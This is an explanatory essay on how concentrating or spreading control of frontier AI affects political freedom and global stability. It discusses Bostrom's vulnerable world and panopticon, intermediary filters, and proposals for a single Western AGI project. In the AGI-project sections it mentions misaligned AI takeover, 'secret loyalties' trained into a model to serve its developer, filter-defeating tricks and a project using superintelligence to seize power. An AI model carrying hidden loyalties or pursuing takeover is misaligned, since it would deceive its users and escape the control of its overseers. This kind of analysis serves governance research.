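# Centralised and decentralised control of advanced AI, and what each means for political freedom

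## What can be centralised, and which freedoms are at stake

The debate over control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who may build the most capable systems, who may use them, and who may stop others from using them. Under fully centralised control, one government, one company or a small group acting together would decide all of this. Under full decentralisation, anyone could own and run a powerful system without asking permission. Most real arrangements fall between the two. For example, a company may train a model in private and then sell access to millions of people on terms it sets.

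Giving almost everyone powerful AI and limiting it to a few people both carry serious dangers. With wide access, a few people may use it to do catastrophic harm, such as making a pathogen, and the risk rises with the number of people who have it. When only a few people have it, they may use it to rule everyone else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed both dangers in a January 2026 essay as "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes the list.

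*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the same dilemma using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens and a state too weak to govern. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state new means of surveillance or by making private groups so capable that the state can no longer govern them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is safe in itself, and that much depends on whether people can hold the decision-makers to account.

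### How a frontier model is made and reached

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Making one takes a great deal of compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The developer uses those chips to run a training program that feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Further training shapes how the model answers and how well it carries out tasks. The finished numbers are the model's weights. They are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

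Most users never handle that file. They type into an app, or their software sends a request over the internet to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the answer comes back the same way. This chain has five points of control, or layers.

| Layer | What central control looks like | What openness looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few states or firms decide who may buy or run AI chips in large numbers | Anyone may buy them |
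| Training | Only approved projects may train frontier models | Any developer may train one |
| Weights | The developer keeps the file secret | Anyone may download, run and alter the file (an open-weight model) |
| Access | A provider decides who gets an account, and for which model | Anyone can reach any model |
| Use | A provider or a state decides which requests get an answer | Users decide for themselves, within ordinary law |

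Control of AI can be centralised at one layer and decentralised at another, so each layer has to be assessed separately. In May 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA and Microsoft announced a laptop chip powerful enough to run a large AI model at home. The model then runs on a machine that the user owns. But Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, points out that an AI agent on such a laptop may still run under permissions that its vendor wrote and can rewrite, which would leave the vendor in control of how the agent is used.

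Controlling one layer also doesn't guarantee control of the others. Bullock and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, so a limit on chips may constrain developers less each year. A regulator who monitored only training runs would also miss improvements that developers make afterwards, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. In work that Bullock and colleagues cite, most of the techniques studied gave gains equal to at least a fivefold increase in training compute, often for less than 1% of the original training cost.

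Each layer can also be centralised to different degrees. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) studies international institutions rather than control of the models themselves, but its findings partly apply here. It treats centralisation as a spectrum, with world trade near the centralised end and environmental treaties far from it. A central body can carry more weight and duplicate less work, but it is slow to set up and adapt, and it gives lobbyists a single target. In a scattered system, only the richest players can afford to send people to every forum. The paper's strongest warning is that a badly designed central body, once locked in, could be worse than none.

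### Intermediaries and their powers

When a model's weights stay on a company's machines, every request passes through an intermediary, an organisation that stands between the model and its users and can pass on, refuse, alter or redirect what they ask. The intermediary is often the developer, but it can also be a cloud company, an employer or a state-licensed provider.

The most obvious power of a company that runs an AI model is to refuse service, either by denying someone an account or by rejecting a single request. To reject single requests, companies rely largely on filters, which are automatic checks that block dangerous or forbidden requests and answers. Filters let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones, which engineers call false positives. Some companies reduce this problem through vetted access, which gives a less restricted model to people or organisations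 that have passed a check.

An intermediary can also route a request to a different model, often a weaker one. Users know when a request has been refused, but a chemistry student whose question goes to a weaker model may get a worse answer and never find out why unless the provider discloses the switch.

The remaining power is to record what users ask. Logs let a provider detect patterns that don't show in any single request, such as one person gathering the instructions for a weapon over twenty innocent-looking conversations. The logs also contain many people's private questions, and anyone who can compel the provider to hand them over can read them. Safety engineers want recording as well as refusal because every safeguard sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training,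 at deployment and in later monitoring.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* argues that liberal constitutions left much intrusive monitoring and restriction to competing private organisations, through workplace policies, credit scores and data brokers, rather than abolishing it. The argument depends heavily on that competition. A person can leave a prying employer for another, but it is less clear where they can go when only three or four companies offer the best models.

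### Three meanings of political freedom

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gives the classic account of freedom as non-interference, in which I am free to the extent that other people do not obstruct what I could otherwise do. Being unable to do something, such as jump ten feet into the air, does not in itself make me unfree. By the same reasoning, people are not less free because a model is too weak to answer their question, but they are less free if a provider withholds a stronger one. Berlin thought non-interference must have limits, because the liberty of some depends on restraining others, and that where to set those limits was a matter of argument and even of haggling.

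Berlin also saw that this idea covers how far control reaches but not who holds it. A "liberal-minded despot" who left his subjects alone could therefore satisfy the idea better than a meddlesome democracy.

Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) start from that gap. They understand freedom as non-domination. In Pettit's definition, which *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies to AI, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two standard examples, a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone and a colony under a distant and idle empire. Both are dominated because the master and the empire could interfere whenever they chose. If the colony wins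 independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, most people would still say it had become freer.

Republican theorists object to power only when it is arbitrary, or uncontrolled, and they disagree about what controls it. On one account, effective rules that everyone knows are enough. On the other, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, as a drinker does when he gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard with orders not to return it on demand. An AI company that binds itself to a published and enforceable rulebook might therefore satisfy the first account but not the second.

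Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that non-domination is a murky name for the simpler idea of secure non-interference, and that it is unclear what freedom a person lacks if their master will almost certainly never act. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character. Moen is unpersuaded and defends a "pure" negative view, on which you are unfree only when someone prevents you from acting, not when they merely have the power to do so. The republican view also has a difficulty, because a community could regulate every detail of life by fair and well-known rules, leaving its members free of domination but with hardly any choices. Non-interference seems to matter for its own sake, and both ideas are needed to protect liberal autonomy, a person's ability to live, think and act by their own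 choices within rights that others must respect.

Freedom can also mean collective self-government, in which the people who must live with a decision share in making it. Berlin thought the wish for this might be as deep as the wish for a free area of action, and perhaps older, but he insisted that they are wishes for different things. The Ash Center at Harvard (2024) applies the idea to AGI, arguing that a few people at very few companies are deciding whether to build something that will affect everyone, and that no board of directors can stand in for a society. A later example came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger allows that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single private firm made the decision without public deliberation.

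### A filter that never makes a mistake

Suppose a company builds a perfect filter that stops every request for help with an attack using a pathogen or on a power station, and nothing else. The historian of chemical warfare, the nurse and the crime novelist still get their answers. If freedom means non-interference, these users have lost none. The would-be attacker has lost some, and on Moen's view any prevention reduces freedom, but few liberals would call that loss unjustified.

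The company can also change the list of forbidden subjects at any time, without notice, and nobody can make it answer for the change. Pettit's definition therefore fits the historian's position as well as the poisoner's. Pettit wrote that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door", or jam or hide it, with almost no consequences. An intermediary can do all of that. It closes the door when it refuses a request, and it comes close to hiding the door when it routes a user to a weaker model without saying so.

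Users may also change their behaviour to suit whoever controls access. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements do not spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, yet he has changed what he does. People who reword or drop a question because they guess that a filter might block it are in much the same position.

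However, a perfect filter need not dominate anyone. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated rules can reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for an official's mood or prejudice. Sparks and Jayaram say this holds only if people can challenge the results and the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A filter could meet these conditions if it were bound by outside rules and people had an effective way to appeal. Whether people governed themselves would still depend on who drew up the list of forbidden subjects.

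### What global stability means

Global stability is the absence of AI-enabled catastrophe, war between great powers, and irreversible seizures of power. Catastrophe covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control, in which AI systems themselves disempower or harm people on a mass scale. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse, loss of control, and the concentration of power among a few humans as the main kinds of very bad outcomes.

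One country's lead in AI could result in war if rival states fear what it might do with that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a world in which the United States gets AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work well before anyone else does. Some writers think this could give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely, even against states with nuclear weapons. It is deeply uncertain whether AI could do this, but rival governments may act on the possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this may lead to a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, and then to an arms race that makes it more likely that everyone loses control of the technology.

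A seizure of power could come from inside a country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The plotters could be officials or company executives. The definition of stability has to rule out such coups, because a permanent dictatorship might be peaceful and would otherwise count as stable. But this includes a small part of political freedom in the definition, so stability and political freedom are not wholly independent tests.

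The parts of stability can also conflict. Keeping the best models in one secure place makes them harder to misuse, but it also makes a coup easier and rivals more nervous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in which a government gains control at its people's expense, but adds that control is not always zero-sum. Several parties can lose it together, for example when many firms depend on the same few AI services and one of those services fails.

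### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. How much dangerous use gets through?
2. Who can refuse a user?
3. Who can give orders to the refuser?
4. Can the user go elsewhere?
5. Can someone contest a decision and have it undone?

Dangerous use has to be measured across all available models, because even a flawless filter on one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable model without a filter.

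The power to refuse and the power to give orders are often held by different bodies. A user sees only the company's refusal, but a ministry or a security agency may be behind it. Stanger gives the example of a United States executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. The process for selecting those models is classified, so users cannot easily judge the government's power.

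Switching AI providers can be difficult. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developers' interfaces in 2025. Stanger adds that people cannot take with them the history and corrections that have made a system useful to them, and wants that context to be as portable as a phone number. Even if switching were easy, it would not help a user whom every provider refuses under the same order. Easy switching also makes it harder to stop dangerous use, because a lenient provider that serves the wrongly refused historian may also serve the poisoner.

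In the republican account set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contesting a decision requires that decision-makers give reasons and expose them to public debate, that everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and that an impartial forum hears the objection. Stanger doubts that a company can create such a forum for itself. Facebook committed more than $200 million to an Oversight Board for its content decisions, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Whether courts and legislatures would do better against the owners of far more capable AI is a separate and harder question.

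A successful appeal does little good if no one can carry out the ruling. A provider can restore a closed account within minutes, but no one can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. A group that has used AI to take over a state is unlikely to keep any court that could order it to step down.

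## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the case for worldwide surveillance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about dangerous technology in general, contains the best-known philosophical case for watching everyone. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

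Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, or confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. People would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

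The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three parts:

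- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

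Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Types of vulnerability and possible responses

| Bostrom's type | How devastation happens | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | "Easy nukes" | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
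| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| Type 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with access is cautious |

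The case for watching individuals is strong only if individuals or small groups could easily cause mass destruction. Domestic surveillance does little to stop a government from launching a first strike, and Bostrom thinks it could even make conflict between states worse. How easy an attack must be to justify surveillance depends on how much harm it would do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, but if the same group could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success anywhere would devastate civilization.

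Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing that reliably prevents attacks, and strong global governance. He expects little from restricting technology in general, since halting invention everywhere would be unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He doesn't see changing motives as a general solution either, because a single remaining fanatic may be able to cause a catastrophe. He therefore argues that general protection requires both policing and global governance.

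The surveillance would have to be worldwide because, if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country refused because its constitution protects privacy.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with an imaginary system called the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a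 drone.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent them from abusing the system. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. It might also save money by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of the system's cost in 2019.

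In a newer calculation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) put the cost of having AI process footage from all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States at about $30 billion a year, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame, and 10 cents per million tokens, which comes to roughly $315 per camera a year. This covers only the processing, and a frame every ten seconds would miss much of what a freedom tag records. But Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, and argues that a shortage of human watchers was the main limit on mass surveillance until now. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance, and notes that police departments in the United States already use software to predict crime.

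Bostrom presents the hypothesis as a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He does not say whether they do. He warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

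Bostrom also argues that states may not have time to build a surveillance system once they need one, because a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction days after the underlying discovery. States could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". On the republican view of freedom, whoever had the power to switch it fully on would dominate everyone else, even if they never used that power.

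### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that n people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small probability p of doing so in a given year. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If their choices are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, although any given person is almost certainly harmless. If all of them need an AI model for the attack, and every request passes through an intermediary that stops 99% of attempts, each person's chance falls to one in 100 million and the yearly risk falls to about 1%.

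*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) used this kind of model to estimate how long civilisations survive, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the chance of lasting y years as (1 − p)^(ny). In the example above, the median time to catastrophe is about eight months without the intermediary and 69 years with it. The intermediary gives people time to build defences, but at 1% a year the total risk still reaches 63% after a century, the same as in one year without the intermediary.

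These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on n multiplied by p, the expected number of attempts each year. If p were one in 10,000, there would be about 100 attempts a year, and the risk would be 63% even with the intermediary. If p were one in 100 million, the risk would be only 1% with no intermediary at all.

Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many people in this group it would take to devastate civilisation. By the same reasoning, cutting attempts a hundredfold would remove roughly one-third to two-thirds of the risk, which is still a large gain but much less than one would expect from a fall from 63% to 1%.

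The formula also rests on assumptions that don't hold in the real world:

**Equal probabilities.** *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* accounts for differences between people by counting someone six times as dangerous as if they were six people. If 100 people had a 1% chance each and everyone else had none, the yearly risk would still be about 63%, but a state that could identify those 100 would have no reason to watch the other 999,900. Differences in skill can also make the intermediary less useful than it looks, because a filter might stop nearly every clumsy attempt but hardly any by the few experts who are most likely to succeed.

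The calculation assumes that people act independently. If all million people acted together or not at all, the yearly risk would be one in a million. Real people are linked more loosely, through shared grievances or imitation, so attacks would tend to cluster. The intermediary's failures may also be linked. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone published a trick that defeated the filter for everyone, the yearly risk would be about 7% instead of 1%. If instead a tenth of the people could run an equally capable model with no filter, the yearly risk would be about 10%.

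The formula counts every attempt that gets past the intermediary as a catastrophe. If defences such as vaccines stopped nine attempts in ten, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to about 10% without the intermediary, and from 1% to 0.1% with it. But if half the danger came from a weapon that no defence could stop, the risk without the intermediary would still be 42%.

### The unilateralist's curse

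People who mean no harm can still cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

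In such a group, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If each of n people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is about 16%, there is about a 50% chance that someone in a group of four takes the step. Screening people for bad intentions would therefore leave some of the danger in place.

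Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a majority vote. They concede that mavericks have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. In the 2016 paper, Bostrom and his co-authors reply that past societies may have been so deferential that a little rashness helped them, which need not be true of modern science.

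### Objections to the surveillance state

A worldwide surveillance state might itself be a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments have always depended on police and soldiers who can refuse orders, and have had to fear protest and revolution. Automated security forces would weaken both checks. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a similar objection to Bostrom's argument. A commenter replied that Bostrom agrees about the danger and offers only a reason for surveillance that other considerations could outweigh. The essay's author accepted that reading but still thought the narrower claim was wrong.

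*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that surveillance can help a regime entrench itself but can also expose bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. It is much less likely to expose a coup plotted by the people who control the surveillance.

Whether the risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how vulnerable the world is. Suppose the surveillance system had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Accepting that risk would make sense if the yearly risk of catastrophe without the system were 63%, but not if it were 1%.

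Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of such people. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. In the simple model, the benefit of a system that stopped 99% of attempts would be cancelled if it multiplied the number of attackers by a hundred, but a system that stopped half would lose its benefit if the number doubled. Ćirković would rather map which technologies are dangerous and limit the spread of totalitarianism.

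A single point of control is also a target for outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a much narrower scheme than worldwide surveillance, in which a government agency monitors AI chips. Even if the agency did not want to abuse its position, outsiders might try to steal its information or use its enforcement powers to disrupt legitimate work.

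Bostrom's answer to this problem is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information the task requires. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as today's societies do. He is hopeful because most existing systems have had little outside oversight or competition, which leaves obvious room for improvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors and then wiping their memories. Such designs could stop an official from snooping, but they offer less protection against a government that can rewrite the software or replace the people whose consent it needs.

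Others would rather improve defences, which is also the idea behind proposals to give everyone a powerful AI. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues, however, that defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom adds that in some domains destruction may always be easier than protection. Better defences can therefore reduce the number of capabilities that need control, but nobody can know in advance that they will make control unnecessary.

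### Total surveillance or control of a few capabilities

Bostrom's argument supports total surveillance only if the means of destruction are so common that there is nothing specific to guard, and neither defences nor narrower controls could be ready in time. His imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery was designed to meet these demanding conditions, but the real atomic bomb does not meet them because states can guard plutonium and enriched uranium.

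If a dangerous capability depends on something scarce, controlling it can reduce the risk without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else needs a synthesis machine. He also favours background checks in some laboratories and stricter checks on customers who buy biotechnology supplies. He thinks it may be prudent to start with these measures, but warns that they cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

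The intermediary in the calculation is this narrower kind of control. It checks what people ask an AI model, which can be very private, but it doesn't film their homes. It works only as long as attackers need that model. Otherwise, governments have to control something else, such as laboratory supplies, or watch people directly.

The case for surveillance is also limited, since Bostrom says that the hypothesis supports a power to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly opposes. That test alone would not protect a small and hated minority, so the list of forbidden acts would also have to stay restricted to those that could cause mass destruction.

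Even a short list needs someone to enforce it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that preventing omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all humans, requires that the power to do so exist somewhere, whether in one place or many. The paper leaves open who should hold that power.

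## A single AGI project, and three ways to limit its owners

A single AGI project could hold the power to prevent an AI catastrophe. The United States government could merge the leading Western developers, or shut down all but one, so that no other project in the West could build frontier models. Supporters hope that a single project would face less pressure to hurry and would be easier to protect from theft. But whoever ran it would have no Western competitor and might be very hard to remove.

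Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the arguments on both sides in *Should there be just one western AGI project* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought. They call AGI development centralised if only one project does pre-training, the long first stage of training. Development by five companies would still count as decentralised, even if all five needed a regulator's permission to train.

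### What a merger would change

Competing developers have reason to release models quickly and skimp on safety work. A merger would remove much of that pressure within the West, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt the gain would be large. Regulators could restrain the companies without a merger, and competition sometimes rewards caution, for example when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

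A single project could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can more safely slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But the Chinese government might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model's weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes chips that the United States can't yet replace. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

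Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company, and few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can give far more attention to one project than to six. They worry especially about "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make an AI serve its developer or a small group, perhaps by slanting its advice. Such biases would be easier to hide with fewer independent experts. But they add that fierce competition can also help a dishonest chief executive, who can use it as an excuse to skip checks.

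A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also attract more determined attacks, and it might be very large. In the paper's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, any of whom could leak secrets. The paper suggests that a merger is more likely to protect the model weights from minor thieves than from China.

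They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became powerful enough to do so. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

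Davidson and Hadshar reject the claim that the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments could also limit a leader's advantage by making it sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods).

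### Replies about AI takeover

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at under 10%, though they acknowledge that many people put it higher. One commenter thought their whole case depended on this estimate, because who owns the AI matters only if the owners stay in control of it.

Suppose that a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent human dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds five. If the takeover risk is 50%, it removes ten and adds five. Two people who agree on these effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they have different estimates of the takeover risk.

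Davidson and Hadshar answer that even someone with a high estimate of takeover risk should hesitate to support a merger, because it might intensify the race with China and raise that risk. They also think it isn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than rule by an AI.

Another commenter applied Bostrom's urn to AGI, treating each project as a draw. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AGI, five projects would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. This favours merging the projects if one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe even when the others are safe. The commenter thought it could, because people are easier to kill or threaten than to protect.

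The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that one company's success could show the others how to do it. They feared a misaligned system with no rivals more than one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. But one of them conceded that having fewer projects could be safer once AI was able to design world-ending weapons. In a later comment, one author was more worried about racing than before and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

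The commenter made a similar calculation about theft. If hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and splitting their effort among three projects cuts the chance to 33% for each, their chance of breaking into at least one rises to 70%. The authors replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and that the American government could probably give two to five projects defences designed to resist other states' hackers.

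Davidson and Hadshar had treated slower progress as a drawback of centralising because it would shrink the lead over China, but one commenter saw it as the best reason to centralise because it would leave more time for safety research. Another commenter opposed a merger because President Trump would choose the person in charge.

### One trainer and many distributors

Davidson has suggested splitting the work so that the central project does as little as possible. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the base models and assess whether they could contribute to a global catastrophe. It could do further training only if those tasks required it, including training AI agents to help with its research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products, assess the safety of particular uses and sell access. Outsiders would monitor the Pre-Training Project closely.

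Suppose a doctor asks an AI for help with a patient whose infection resists every antibiotic. The training body has already influenced the answer. If its assessors thought detailed knowledge of resistant bacteria was too dangerous, they might have removed it from the training data, and the body's terms of supply might forbid distributors from putting it back.

Her question then goes to a distributor that has adapted the model for medicine. The distributor's filter may block it or send it to a weaker model, in which case she can try a competitor. If the distributor runs the model on its own machines, the training body never sees her question. If the training body keeps the weights and runs the model for everyone, it could also read or block her question.

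| Who | What they could refuse | Where the doctor could turn |
|---|---|---|
| Training body | To teach a model something, release it, or supply a distributor | An older or foreign model |
| Distributor | An account or a single request | Another distributor |
| Government | Permission to release a model or to answer a type of question | The courts, or the next election |

Davidson's outline leaves open who would hold the weights. Giving them to more than five companies would create more places to steal them from, and the training body couldn't take them back. If the training body kept them, it could watch and control how they're used, which is the power the split is meant to take away from it.

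The doctor's choice of distributor protects her from one company's excessive caution or prejudice. It doesn't help if the training body has left something out of the model, or if the government gives every distributor the same order. Because the distributors all sell versions of one model, every version has that model's faults.

The split is supposed to end the race to the bottom within the West, because only one body could increase the compute used in pre-training. But the distributors would still compete to improve the model afterwards, and they could use the cheap methods that Bullock and colleagues describe. A model that passed its safety assessment in January might be considerably more capable by June, so someone would have to test it again.

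Davidson also expects the split to prevent monopoly prices. Competition among the distributors would keep down what they charge the doctor, but a sole supplier could still overcharge the distributors, so a regulator would need to control the supplier's terms with them as well.

The training body could also break the rules. It would have the strongest model before anyone else, along with AI agents it was allowed to build for research. It could use those agents for other purposes, delay a release, or train a secret loyalty into the base model, which every distributor's product might then inherit. Distributors' engineers could look for such a loyalty, especially if they had the weights, but finding one would not give them the power to stop the training body. Davidson accepts that more work is needed to establish whether anyone could reliably limit the body's power.

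### A coalition of democracies

Davidson's split needs a government strong enough to police the monopoly. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers a future in which no outside government is that strong. It argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if developers can make AI do what they intend, the project's board would probably have the final say over the AGI and the systems it helped to build. If AI then began improving AI very quickly, a process called an intelligence explosion, the project might soon have a superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. They imagine the project automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing anyone from developing a rival.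 The board would decide whether to give power back, for example by publishing the weights.

This might never happen, because progress could hit bottlenecks or competitors could catch up within months. MacAskill and Hadshar think the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers.

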